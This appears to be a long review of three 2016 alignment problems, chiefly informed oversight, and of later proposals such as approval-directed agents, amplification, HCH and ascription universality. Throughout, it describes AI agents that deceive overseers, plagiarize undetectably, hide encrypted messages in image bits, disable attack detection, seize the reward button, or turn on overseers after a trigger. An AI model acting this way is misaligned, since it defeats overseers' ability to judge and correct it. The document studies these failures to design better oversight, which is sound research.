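# Informed oversight, robust human imitation and environmental goals: what became of three alignment problems from 2016

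## Three problems set out in 2016 and what would count as solving them

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and run them intend. Much of it concerns machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from data rather than having a programmer specify it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a survey of eight open problems in the field.

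Until then, MIRI had worked mainly on the mathematics of ideal reasoning, under an agenda from 2014. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), published on 27 July, announced that the institute would now give about half of its time to the new agenda. Taylor explained the choice to a general audience in a talk, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The agenda assumes that future systems will resemble present machine learning but be more powerful, that artificial general intelligence may arrive within a couple of decades, and that people should want to build "task-directed" systems, which pursue a fairly concrete objective, such as curing cancer, with a moderate amount of human help. Taylor was not confident that all three assumptions were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve attention.

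The paper illustrates the four researchers' aim with a team that asks an advanced system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search widely through possible remedies. It might well reject a plan to build robotic laboratories everywhere, which would run experiments quickly but do great damage to the biosphere. People can easily tell these plans apart, but when they try to write the difference as a formula, it usually rewards something they did not want.

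The first four of the eight problems are how to build systems that notice when their training data leave the right answer open (inductive ambiguity identification), imitate humans at difficult tasks (robust human imitation), act in ways that an overseer can assess (informed oversight), and pursue goals about the world rather than about sensor readings (generalizable environmental goals). The other four are how to build systems that form concepts that exclude bizarre edge cases (conservative concepts), limit their side effects (impact measures), stop once they have achieved a goal well enough (mild optimization), and lack the usual incentives to deceive operators or compete for resources (averting instrumental incentives).

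### Policies, rewards and overseers

A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more common. The designers can therefore convey what they want only through the reward. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a learner that plays video games for points. If it finds a glitch that yields a very high score, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the part of the game the programmers cared about. A more capable learner finds more glitches, so greater capability can make the outcome worse.

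Unlike games, novels and research plans do not come with a score, so somebody has to supply one. The *overseer* is the person or system that evaluates another system's outputs and so sets its reward. An early example is TAMER, a framework that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, in which a learner pursues a human trainer's short-term approval.

Paul Christiano, whose ideas strongly influenced the sections on imitation and oversight, described a more general design, the *approval-directed agent*. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over, and takes the action with the highest estimate. An agent with its own goal would instead pick whatever best served that goal, whether or not anyone approved. Taylor and colleagues thought approval was a promising target because it might be relatively easy to formalize without many harmful side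 effects. But the agent's choices are only as good as the ratings. In *Scalable AI control*, an essay on the Arbital website, Christiano imagines a world-class party planner that learns from a less expert user's ratings. Training pushes it towards the plan that looks good to the user, which may not make the best party.

### Three places to get a goal from

If nobody can write the goal down, a system could copy a person instead. Robust human imitation is the problem of training a system to do what a trusted human would have done, given time to think. The paper reduces this to a system A that is trained on many of one person's earlier answers to questions, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and must then produce the answer y that the same person would give to a new question x. The open question is how to train A with some statistical guarantee that its answers eventually become good and stay good.

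A different source is a person's judgement of what the system has done, as in the approval-directed agent. Informed oversight is the problem of how to train a system to act so that an overseer can accurately assess its performance. For example, a system meant to write original novels could plagiarize undetected even if it were much less intelligent than its human reader, because copying and rewording a book is easier than finding the original among all existing books. Christiano suggested having the system deliver a report with each action, in this case a list of the works the story draws on.

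The goal could also refer directly to the state of the world. Here the task is to put a sandwich in a room, and the training signal comes from a camera, a scale and a human who presses a button at the sight of food. A fake sandwich of the right weight and appearance would produce the same signal as a real one, so the training data fit both "put food in the room" and "fool the camera, the scale and the human". The problem of generalizable environmental goals is to train a system that would not rate the fake highly even if it could make one.

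These are alternatives, but each runs into the difficulty of oversight. For imitation, one training method the paper considers is the generative adversarial network, in which a second system B tries to tell A's answers from the human's, and A learns to fool B. If B can assess grammar but not content, A learns only to write grammatical answers. B is in effect an overseer, and Taylor asks in a talk for MIRI whether B has to be smarter than A, and by how much. The sandwich task has a human overseer in the room, but a capable robot could also take the reward button away and press it itself. Only a goal that the system understands as a fact about the world would stop the design from depending mainly on the overseer's verdict, and the paper has no finished method for specifying such a goal.

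### What a solution has to achieve

Taylor and colleagues appear to set four conditions for a solution, though they do not number them. A method must keep working as systems become more capable, give guarantees and not only good average results, work even if the system is deceptive, and add little overhead.

According to "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system's ignorance of something it could discover, or on its failure to think of a particular strategy. The idea that solutions should scale with capability comes from Christiano, whose Arbital essay gives the example of a user who rewards a learner by pressing a button. He thought this was fine for the systems of the time, but a much more capable learner would be liable to manipulate, deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. Capability can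 grow in different ways, so a method can only scale with some particular kind of progress, and Christiano asks for the foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers and better optimization. For systems that learn from feedback, he proposes checking whether the method would still work if the system literally chose the output with the highest reward, a test that a sandwich detector fails however many sensors it has.

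Taylor and colleagues have in mind guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". This is far from normal practice in machine learning. Conformal prediction, for instance, a statistical method, returns a set of possible answers and can ensure that the set contains the true one about 95% of the time. They consider this insufficient because a single error could be very harmful.

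Their precedent for something stronger is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner keeps all the hypotheses that have done well so far. It answers a new input only if these hypotheses agree to within a margin ε. Otherwise it outputs the symbol ⊥, for "don't know", and a human supplies the label. In the simplest case, one of N candidate rules is correct and the labels contain no noise. Each label the human supplies then eliminates at least one wrong rule, so the learner asks at most N − 1 times and never gives a wrong answer. The limit on questions matters as much as the absence of errors, because a learner that always output ⊥ would make no errors but would be useless.

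Efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple cases, such as small finite sets of hypotheses and low-dimensional linear ones. They also need the truth to be among the hypotheses, which Taylor did not expect in the real world. The position was worse for informed oversight, where she and her co-authors write that much work remained before anyone would understand what sort of guarantee to ask for. The general idea of the condition is therefore clear, but for informed oversight it has no exact statement against which to check a method.

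Performance matters because people may not use a safe system that performs much worse than an unsafe one. The paper warns that if alignment techniques fail to scale with intelligence, large gaps will open between what people can achieve safely with machine learning and what they can achieve efficiently. Christiano gives the example of a car that learns to copy a human driver. However good the learning system becomes, the car will also copy the few hundred milliseconds that the human needs to react to a brake light, so the gap widens as learning systems improve. The paper's conclusion rejects solutions that work in theory but are "prohibitively expensive in practice". Taylor's talk rules out an exponential slowdown, and Christiano would be happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy. Neither says where between these two the limit falls.

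The paper argues that a learner capable of representing what its programmers believe and want would have an incentive to deceive them. If they discovered a defect in its objective, they would repair it, and the repaired system would pursue something else. This would make the present objective less likely to be achieved, so the learner has a reason to conceal the defect. A learner that competently pursues the wrong objective would have this reason even without any hostility. The paper cites only theoretical work in support: discussions by Nick Bostrom and by Yudkowsky, and a simple formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. It does not claim that the systems of 2016 behaved in this way.

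### Informed oversight and scalable oversight

The possibility of deception also separates informed oversight from "scalable oversight". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano also co-authored, had listed scalable oversight as one of five problems for experimental work a month before MIRI's announcement. Scalable oversight assumes that the designer knows the correct objective, or at least can evaluate it, but that it isn't practical to do so often.

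Amodei and colleagues use an office-cleaning robot as their running example. The real objective might be how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the designers also use signals that are easy to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. Amodei and colleagues propose to study this as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on its performance in all of them. It has to learn which of the easy signals predict the real reward, and under what conditions. They also expect this to encourage some honesty. Hiding a mess under the rug makes the user's cheerful reaction a worse predictor of the real reward, so the robot should learn not to do it.

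That reasoning holds as long as the thorough evaluation is correct, which means that someone eventually looks under the rug. With the plagiarized novel, even a thorough evaluation can fail, because a critic may read the book for a week and never come across the one it copies. Taylor and colleagues therefore treat scalable oversight as the problem of feedback that takes a lot of resources to get, and informed oversight as the problem of systems that are complex and potentially deceptive, even when feedback is easy to get. More resources for evaluation help with the first problem but may not help with the second.

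The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted since 2016. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem to the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour to be evaluated. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the 2016 definition next to a 2022 one by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *The Oversight Game* (2025) attributes a question of this newer kind to the 2016 paper, although Amodei and colleagues framed theirs in terms of expense. The newer meaning is closer to informed oversight but still differs from it, because a system can outperform its supervisors without misleading them, and the plagiarist in the MIRI example misleads a reader who is more intelligent than it is.

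Later researchers drew on both lists; *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), for example, names the two papers among its foundations. Informed oversight led to the most lines of later work: amplification, where copies of a model help a human to judge; debate, where two systems argue before a judge; eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to train a model to report the information it has; and, through the newer work on scalable oversight, experiments that train a strong model on a weaker one's labels. Human imitation supplies the human at the centre of amplification and the reference behaviour that quantilizers and the KL penalty keep a system close to. Research on reward tampering, in which a system alters the process that produces its reward, continues the problem of environmental goals.

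## Informed oversight: how a weaker system can mislead a stronger overseer

In March 2016 Christiano described informed oversight as a game between two systems, A and B. A receives an input x and produces an output y. B, the overseer, sees x and y and returns a score, B(x, y), which becomes A's reward. The intended objective is a different quantity, U(x, y), the true value of the output. The problem is to set up the training so that A maximizes U as well as its abilities allow, although the only feedback it receives is B's score.

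Christiano assumed that B is stronger than A and has better information. This matched the training scheme he was working on, in which the overseer would always have more computing power than the system it was judging. The assumption also makes the problem look easy. If A tries something bad, a smarter B should notice and give it a low score, and A should learn to stop.

This works only if B's score is what Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls an efficient estimate of U relative to A, meaning that B can make mistakes but A can't predict them. If A can predict which outputs B will overrate, those outputs earn the highest reward, and training will push A towards them. Even a weaker A can often predict this, because while producing y it computes things that B, which receives only the finished output, never computes.

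### Copied novels and hidden messages

In the case of the plagiarized novel, A has one fact that B lacks, namely which book it copied. Taylor and colleagues point out that a reader with both books side by side could still see the copying, so B mainly needs the title. Christiano discussed the similar case of original paintings and thought B could sometimes recover such a fact. If A consults an external memory as it works, B can check which pictures it looked at. But if A's weights absorbed a particular painting's features during training, no such record exists, and he thought getting the information to B would take new techniques.

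Taylor and colleagues add an example that they admit is less plausible but shows the difficulty more clearly. A has to produce pictures of cats, and B has to make sure that A is not sending messages to a third system, C. The lowest-order bits of a digital picture barely affect how it looks, and in a picture without a hidden message they would be random. A can replace them with a message encrypted with C's public key. Only C has the private key needed to decrypt it. B cannot distinguish the encrypted bits from random ones, even if B is much more intelligent than A. B therefore has to give both kinds of picture the same score, so A has no reason to leave the message out.

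In other cases A can at least help B check. In a Sudoku example from Arbital, B wants a partly filled grid that someone could complete. A solves the whole puzzle and hands in some of the squares. Even if B is better at Sudoku than A, it may not see that these squares belong to a full solution, but A can prove it by showing the rest. According to a comment on the Arbital page, good work has a short proof in this case, so it is easy to reward A for supplying one. There is no short proof that a cat picture contains no hidden message. A can only prove that a picture does contain one, by revealing the message and showing B how it was encrypted. That would lower A's score, so B has to find a way to get A to argue against its own output.

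### The same problem as a count of queries

Christiano also gave a toy model in which the only cost is the number of times a system queries an oracle. The oracle is a function that both A and B can look up but whose answers otherwise seem random. Suppose, in one simple version, that x is a string of 20 bits and that A has to find a much longer string y for which the oracle returns x. (This version and its figures are illustrative arithmetic, not Christiano's own.)

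An honest A tries strings at random. Each has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of working, so the search takes about 2²⁰ queries, or roughly a million. But the oracle also has a back door that takes one query. If A makes up any 160-bit string z and queries the pair (x, z), the oracle returns a y that is certain to pass. U is high for strings found by the honest search and low for strings obtained through the back door.

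B can confirm with a single query that y passes, but both kinds of string pass. To catch the cheat by brute force, B has to query (x, z) for one z after another until y turns up, and there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible strings z, more than 10⁴⁸. An overseer with a billion times the budget of the honest search could try fewer than one in 10³³ of them. A knows z because A made it up. If B could read z in A's memory, B would need only one query to catch the cheat.

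In this model, making B stronger by any realistic amount does not help as long as B sees only x and y. The incentive also favors cheating, because both strategies earn the same reward but cheating takes about a millionth of the effort. A learner limited to a few thousand queries will hardly ever succeed any other way. The obvious remedy is to let B inspect A's computation. Arbital lists this as an attempted solution, with the drawback that B must then understand something about how A works internally. A remedy that assumed little about A's design would be better.

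### Paying for information

Christiano's proposal that A deliver a report along with each action is a remedy of this kind. A supplies whatever B needs, so B does not have to understand A's internals. One of the proposal's two difficulties is deciding what a report should look like. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not hidden messages, and Taylor and colleagues ask what format would be open-ended enough to expose a third offence nobody had thought of.

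The other difficulty is getting A to fill in the report truthfully. Taylor and colleagues want the report to be as informative as possible, even when it lowers the action's score. A natural approach is to reward A for B + λ·Info, where B is the overseer's score for the action after reading the report, Info measures how much the overseer learned from the report, and λ sets the weight given to Info. Suppose A can write an original story of moderate quality, copy a masterpiece without saying so, or copy it and say so. With invented values for B and Info, the rewards are as follows.

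| What A does | B | Info | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Hidden plagiarism | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Disclosed plagiarism | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

No value of λ makes the original score highest. It beats hidden plagiarism only if 0.6 + 0.1λ > 0.9, which requires λ above 3, and it beats disclosed plagiarism only if 0.6 + 0.1λ > 0.2 + λ, which requires λ below about 0.44. A's best option is hidden plagiarism when λ is below 0.7 and disclosed plagiarism when λ is above it.

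This happens because an honest writer has little to disclose. Rewarding information partly rewards doing something worth confessing, and the commenter on Arbital warns that A will choose actions that give it more to report. With these values, an original work would need a score above 0.83 to win at any λ, which is nearly the score of the undetected copy, and writers who can score that high don't need much oversight.

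### Attempts to repair the incentive

The problem comes from adding the two rewards together, so one repair is to keep them separate. A is a neural network, and training adjusts it along gradients, which give the direction in which each parameter should change to raise the reward. The designers could use the gradient of B to adjust the part of A that picks the action, and the gradient of Info to adjust the part that writes the report. The reporting part would then gain nothing by withholding information, and the acting part would gain nothing by misbehaving so that the report had something to disclose. If the report always exposed plagiarism, the acting part would receive 0.6 for original work and 0.2 for a copy, so it would produce original work.

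However, the acting part still earns 0.9 whenever the report fails to expose a copy. Training therefore favours ways of copying that the reporting part cannot recognize, so the two parts of A are trained against each other. The repair works only if the reporting part can always find out what the acting part has done, so the oversight problem recurs inside A. It is also unclear how to divide a network whose two outputs depend on the same intermediate computations.

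#### Rewarding variety

Taylor instead attributed the problem to B often giving the same high score to many different outputs, so that A may pick any of them, including bad ones. A would not have this choice if the task had only one best answer and that answer was good. She therefore proposed that A choose a probability distribution p over outputs instead of a single output. A's reward is the average of B's scores under p, minus a constant c times the divergence of p from some reference distribution q. The best p then gives each output y a probability proportional to q(y)·e^(B(y)/c). A imitates q when c is large, but the original problem returns when c is small.

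In the cat example, q would make all patterns of low-order bits equally likely. B scores all these patterns the same, so the best p also makes them equally likely, which leaves no room for messages. If A always sent messages, it would lose reward because its output would have too little *entropy* (randomness).

Christiano replied that the training process would have to measure this entropy. If a picture has 1,000 low-order bits and A fills them by encrypting one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages, the output has at most 100 bits of entropy, but any observer without C's private key will take it for 1,000. A second model that estimates how varied A's outputs are would fail for the same reason B does. Taylor suggested that A could build its output from reversible random steps with known probabilities, so the entropy would be easy to add up. Christiano objected that A could then use only computations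 that someone could reconstruct in full from the output, and he suspected that this excluded the hard cases. Taylor's next version allowed A some leftover information at a penalty, but she did not know whether it would be practical for complex agents.

He also objected that a reward for variety could favour bad plans even if the entropy were known exactly. A good plan may leave little choice in any step, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step leaves the others free to vary. B would then give high ratings to far more bad plans than good ones. Taylor agreed that the designers would also have to set up the task so that the favoured distribution was desirable.

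#### Rewarding each disclosure once

William Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* kept the sum of B and Info but let the overseer learn. B scores an action before reading its explanation, but knows all earlier explanations. Info counts only what B could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

With the invented values from the table and λ = 1, A's first act of plagiarism earns a total of 1.9. B gives it 0.9 because it has not yet read the confession, and the confession earns another 1. After that, B can recognize the trick, so the next copy scores 0.2 and the next confession earns nothing. Original work, which scores 0.6 or a little more, becomes the better choice. Each action is a separate training episode, so A has no reason to save up its confessions or to perform badly now for a later reward.

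The scheme depends on explanations that carry over from one case to the next. Once A explains its rewriting scheme, B can look for it in other novels, but if A explains that a cat picture contained an encrypted message, B still cannot pick out the next picture that contains one. Saunders acknowledges that the method does not help with this kind of deception. He also expects A to find it hard to learn to explain, since A is rewarded only once for each type of explanation. And A may be able to carry out a deceptive strategy some time before it can explain it well enough. During that period A is misaligned and nobody can detect it. He hopes for alignment in the limit, once A has explained every strategy. This is much weaker than an assurance that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain date.

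#### Rare checks with enormous penalties

Another proposal by Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, does not require explanations from A. B needs only a check that catches a forbidden action with any probability p above zero. When the check catches one, A receives a penalty proportional to 1/p. Saunders takes the idea from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a penalty must be larger the less certain it is.

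Suppose a library holds a million books and B compares each essay with one of them at random. A copied essay has a one in a million chance of being compared with its source. If it otherwise earns 0.9 and the penalty for detected copying is a million, its expected reward is about 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so an original essay that earns 0.6 does better. The same method works for the toy model, where B tries a single random z and the penalty is about 2¹⁶⁰.

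Given that number, no training run would ever include the penalty, so a learner that adjusts only to the rewards it receives would keep cheating. Saunders openly states that the method assumes A models the reward rule correctly, including the penalty it never receives. Even with a million books, the penalty would be so rare and so large that ordinary reinforcement learning would struggle with it.

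Saunders identifies a different weakness when A is unsure whether an action is forbidden. For example, A may write something original that resembles, by chance, a book it never read. An essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble existing books than an essay on an obscure blog post, so A will write about the blog post even if B would value the Shakespeare essay more. A also gains by choosing actions that B is least likely to catch if they turn out to be forbidden. Both distortions would disappear if B knew the exact probability of detection for each action and scaled the penalty to it, but Saunders calls this unrealistic. A lower bound on the probability would still deter A from actions it knew to be forbidden, but would remove only part of its excessive caution.

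Plagiarism is also convenient to check for because B has a known set of sources to compare against, the books in the library. For deception in general, Saunders suggests that B could look at random places in A's memory, or read random strings of advice about how A might be cheating. Most of these strings would be nonsense, and some might persuade B that a safe action is forbidden.

None of this was tested on a real learner, though Saunders, in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, described a possible way to reproduce the problem. A network has to rewrite data so that they stay close to the original but no longer reveal a sensitive variable. The overseer learns from half of each rewritten batch to predict the variable, then tries to predict it in the other half. The network is rewarded when the overseer fails, and also for hiding the variable in a form that it can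 decode itself, which gives it a reason to deceive. Its report to the overseer is a copy of its decoder, and it chooses how honest to be by setting how much noise to add to that copy. Saunders expected the network to find codes that it could read and the overseer could not, but the proposal contains no results.

### What the overseer has to know

Christiano returned to the problem in a 2019 post, which Rohin Shah summarized in the Alignment Newsletter. The post makes explicit that the overseer must know everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is, and that being more capable in general is not enough.

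The post's main example is an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. Its owner gives it a high reward when there appears to have been no attack. The agent can earn this by protecting the system, or by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. The stakes are clearer than in the plagiarized novel example, and the overseer has a different disadvantage. With the novel, it had too many books to search, but here it may see every bit that crosses the network and still not understand what the bits do.

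If the overseer knows what the agent knows, a short argument shows that the reward is right. Let the reward for an action a be r = E[U(a)], the value the overseer expects a to have. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher reward, and it takes a₁ over a₂. Then the overseer expects a₁ to be better than a₂. We trust the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and our own, so we should expect a₁ to be better too. Shah found this the most convincing use of *ascription universality*, Christiano's name for the property such an overseer would have. The argument is sound, but it does not explain how to build the overseer, which is the difficult part.

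It also assumes that the agent behaves in new situations as it did in training. The newsletter gives the deliberately silly example of an agent that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a product of two very large primes. During training the agent doesn't really know that it will later turn on its overseer, so an overseer who knows everything the agent knows at that point may not know it either.

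In discussion of the post, a reader asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action it didn't understand. Christiano answered that every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that it doesn't, so the rule does not single out the dangerous ones. The rule would also put the agent at a disadvantage to agents without it, because it would have to avoid actions that reliably turn out well for reasons that are hard to discover. If the overseer instead rewards whatever has seemed to work, the agent may again know something about the action that the overseer doesn't.

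Christiano did not think asking the agent for an explanation was enough either. Training adjusts an agent's parameters over many examples, and the agent can learn patterns in the data that are too complicated for a short explanation to convey. The overseer can study the same data but may not learn as much from them. An overseer that does learn as much will probably need more computation than the agent. Christiano thought this was acceptable as long as the overseer did not have to judge every action. An overseer that needs ten times as much computation as the agent, for example, could be used to score fewer than one action in ten. Whether learning from such sparse rewards would keep pace with ordinary reinforcement learning was a separate question.

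Christiano noted that by the end of 2016 he no longer ranked informed oversight as the most serious problem. But in the 2019 discussion he still described it as something amplification needed to solve to be a good training method.

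## Amplification: building the overseer out of many assisted humans

Amplification is Christiano's proposal for producing a sufficiently informed overseer. A person who can question several copies of a model should be able to answer harder questions than either the person or the model alone. Forming this team is the *amplification* step. Developers then train a single new model on the team's answers, which is the *distillation* step. With copies of the new model, the person should be able to answer harder questions still.

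Christiano proposed ALBA, an early version of amplification, in 2016. An unaided human trains the first agent, which is weak. After that, an amplified version of the latest agent trains the next one. The overseer is therefore always stronger than the agent it trains, as informed oversight assumes.

### The training loop and its first test

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a working procedure called iterated amplification. A human H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help answer it. The model X answers the subquestion, H asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions H answers the original question. X then learns to predict H's final answer from the original question alone.

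At first X answers at random, so H does well only on questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on X for easy subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and this model generates the data that X learns from.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero improve through a similar loop, but iterated amplification has no outside score like the result of a game. Its only standard for a good answer is how H chooses subquestions and combines the results.

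Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial tasks. In one, a rule sends each of 64 elements to another element, and X must find where an element ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. H can look up the result of a single application. To find the result of 13 applications, H asks X where the element ends up after six, asks where the resulting element ends up after six more, and looks up the last application. X therefore has to learn six applications before it can learn 13. Learning six depends in turn on three, which H can work out with three lookups. The other tasks included finding the distance between two points in a network and computing the value of a variable that depends on a chain of others.

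X, the model trained by iterated amplification, learned all five tasks. It needed modestly more training steps than a model trained directly on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. The direct method used tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question.

The split does not have to be efficient. In the network task, H asks X for the first step of the route, which is the same question H is trying to answer. H then compares X's suggestion with an alternative, such as a random neighbouring point, and keeps the closer one. X can learn from this process as long as it improves the answer at all.

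However, H was a short program in all these experiments. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether humans can split up interesting real tasks. The tests also left out the central difficulty of informed oversight, because X was only predicting answers and had no incentive to mislead H.

### One question at two levels

Christiano described the idealized limit of this process in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), an essay he first posted in January 2016. He imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh in effect consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano named the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

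In an example from the 2018 paper, Hugh has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. He asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The copy who gets the cost question asks other copies what each design costs to build, what it costs to maintain, and how to weigh present costs against future ones.

The copies might reply, for example, that design A costs $4 billion to build and $100 million a year to maintain, while design B costs $3 billion and $180 million a year (these figures are invented). Another copy recommends discounting future costs at 3% a year. At that rate, A costs about $6.0 billion over 30 years and B about $6.5 billion. The copy in charge of costs reports that A is cheaper, and Hugh weighs this against what he has heard about usefulness and risk.

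At a discount rate of 8%, B would have been slightly cheaper. The choice of rate is partly a value judgement. A copy of Hugh made it while answering the question, so nobody had to write it into a reward function. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such judgements while it learns to answer well.

If each copy asks three questions, the twentieth level of the tree alone contains about 3.5 billion copies, so nobody would run such a tree. Training uses one step of decomposition at a time, and the finished model answers directly, perhaps by a method quite different from the tree's.

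A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that the definition is circular and may have several solutions, some of them weird. For instance, if Hugh passes a question on unchanged and repeats the reply, a machine that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" both fit the definition. A tree with a fixed number of levels avoids this, because the copies at the bottom must answer without help.

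### Copying the team or seeking its approval

In the 2018 experiments, X copied the team's answers, but for many important applications Christiano and colleagues expected to learn a reward function from the team and train X to maximize it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes imitative amplification, which trains the model to copy the team, from approval-based amplification, which trains it to get the team's approval.

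With unlimited data, model size and training time, imitative amplification leads to HCH, a tree that contains only humans. Its safety then depends on who these people are and how they work together. Imitative amplification is robust human imitation with an assisted human instead of an unaided one, and it needs the same guarantee that the model copies the human faithfully.

In approval-based amplification, the model is an approval-directed agent whose overseer is the team. In the limit, every human in the tree consults a model that has learned to win another human's approval, and that human consults another such model. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that this tree is safe, because any of the models might game its overseer. So the problem of informed oversight arises at every level.

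The approval-based version may still be more useful, because a model could propose ideas that no human would have had but that humans can recognize as good. Designers could recover HCH by having the human rate each answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it. But those ratings would not reward the model for offering better ideas than the human's.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes a third version, *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents from earlier rounds help a user to evaluate a new agent. With the plagiarized novel, one helper might search for copied passages. A separate model learns from the user's feedback to predict the reward, and the new agent learns to maximize that prediction. Hubinger notes that this can teach an agent long-term strategies that approval of single answers would not encourage. It could also lead the agents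 in the tree to compete for influence over the final answer.

### What the team has to know

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define precisely what it means for an overseer to know everything the agent knows. He calls this property ascription universality.

Let E₁ stand for the overseer's beliefs, E₂ for the agent's and E for our own. Each gives an expected value for any quantity X. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the agent's if

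E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever we learn about what the overseer and the agent believe, our best estimate of X is the estimate we expect the overseer to give. Hearing the agent's opinion never gives us a reason to depart from the overseer's.

For example, let X be 1 if a novel is plagiarized and 0 if it is not. Suppose we learn that the overseer puts the chance of plagiarism at 5%, while the agent that wrote the novel puts it at 99%. We would believe the agent, so the left side of the equation is about 0.99 and the right side is 0.05, which means this overseer does not dominate the agent.

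No overseer could meet a requirement to be more accurate about every quantity, because even a person who learns a true fact will revise some of their other beliefs in the wrong direction.

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, so Christiano considers a family of overseers A[C], one for each computation C to be judged, with A[C] ideally only slightly more powerful than C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. Such an overseer would know about any trick the agent had found, so we could trust the rewards it gives. Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH has this property.

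We find out what the overseer believes by asking it. The agent may be hiding something, so for the agent the definition covers every "reasonable" way of ascribing beliefs, not just asking. For example, one could infer from a chess program's moves how much it values a pawn. Or, if a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, one could conclude that it knows the number is prime.

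Christiano calls the word "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in the definition. Roughly, the method of ascribing beliefs must not do the hard work itself. Shah gives the example of a program that answers "yes" to everything. It answers correctly when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to say that it believes the theorem. The condition on Φ, which Christiano calls "nice", is also only roughly defined.

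Dominance also depends on whose beliefs E represents. An overseer may be universal from one person's point of view but not from the point of view of someone who knows a fact the overseer doesn't. The definition also ensures only that we *expect* the overseer not to be fooled. Christiano accepts this because the case for worrying about AI is itself an expectation that something will go wrong. This assurance is still weaker than the guarantees Taylor and colleagues wanted in 2016.

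Even if the definition were exact, someone would have to build an overseer that satisfied it. Christiano expects that people who receive arbitrarily complex inputs will sometimes behave badly, so he would restrict each human in the tree to a small set of inputs. But this excludes any knowledge that people can use only on larger inputs, and a team without that knowledge is not universal from our point of view. He also lists several practical designs, including HCH with tools for inspecting the agent's computation, and thinks none is plausibly universal without a further mechanism.

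### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky set out his doubts about the whole scheme in 2018, and Christiano replied to them in detail. Yudkowsky's first doubt was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He compared such a system to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. If kind people each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, their kindness has no effect on what the computation does.

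Christiano agreed that aligned agents could carry out a harmful process without realizing it, and he did not claim that combining aligned agents always produces an aligned system. He thought a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimizes for the wrong goal. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing such optimization. This makes the aim clearer, but someone still has to show that each round of amplification and training is free of harmful optimization.

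Yudkowsky also worried about errors in imitation. He thought that an exact copy of a trustworthy human would be equally trustworthy, and this interested him most in the scheme. But he expected exact imitation to require a system more intelligent than the person it copied. If the copy were only good enough to pass for human, it could contain any flaw that humans cannot detect. He gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also manipulates the computer's memory to send phone signals. Testing the program on cubes would never reveal the signals. The next round would imitate a team of imperfect imitations, so it might add new errors to the old ones.

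Christiano did not think perfect imitation was plausible either. He could accept agents that made many mistakes, provided they were not optimizing for something harmful. To ensure this, he relied on informed oversight and on ways to find situations where an agent would behave badly. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either turned out to be impossible. Amplification therefore provides a more capable overseer but does not replace informed oversight, because the overseer still needs some way to see the model's reasoning.

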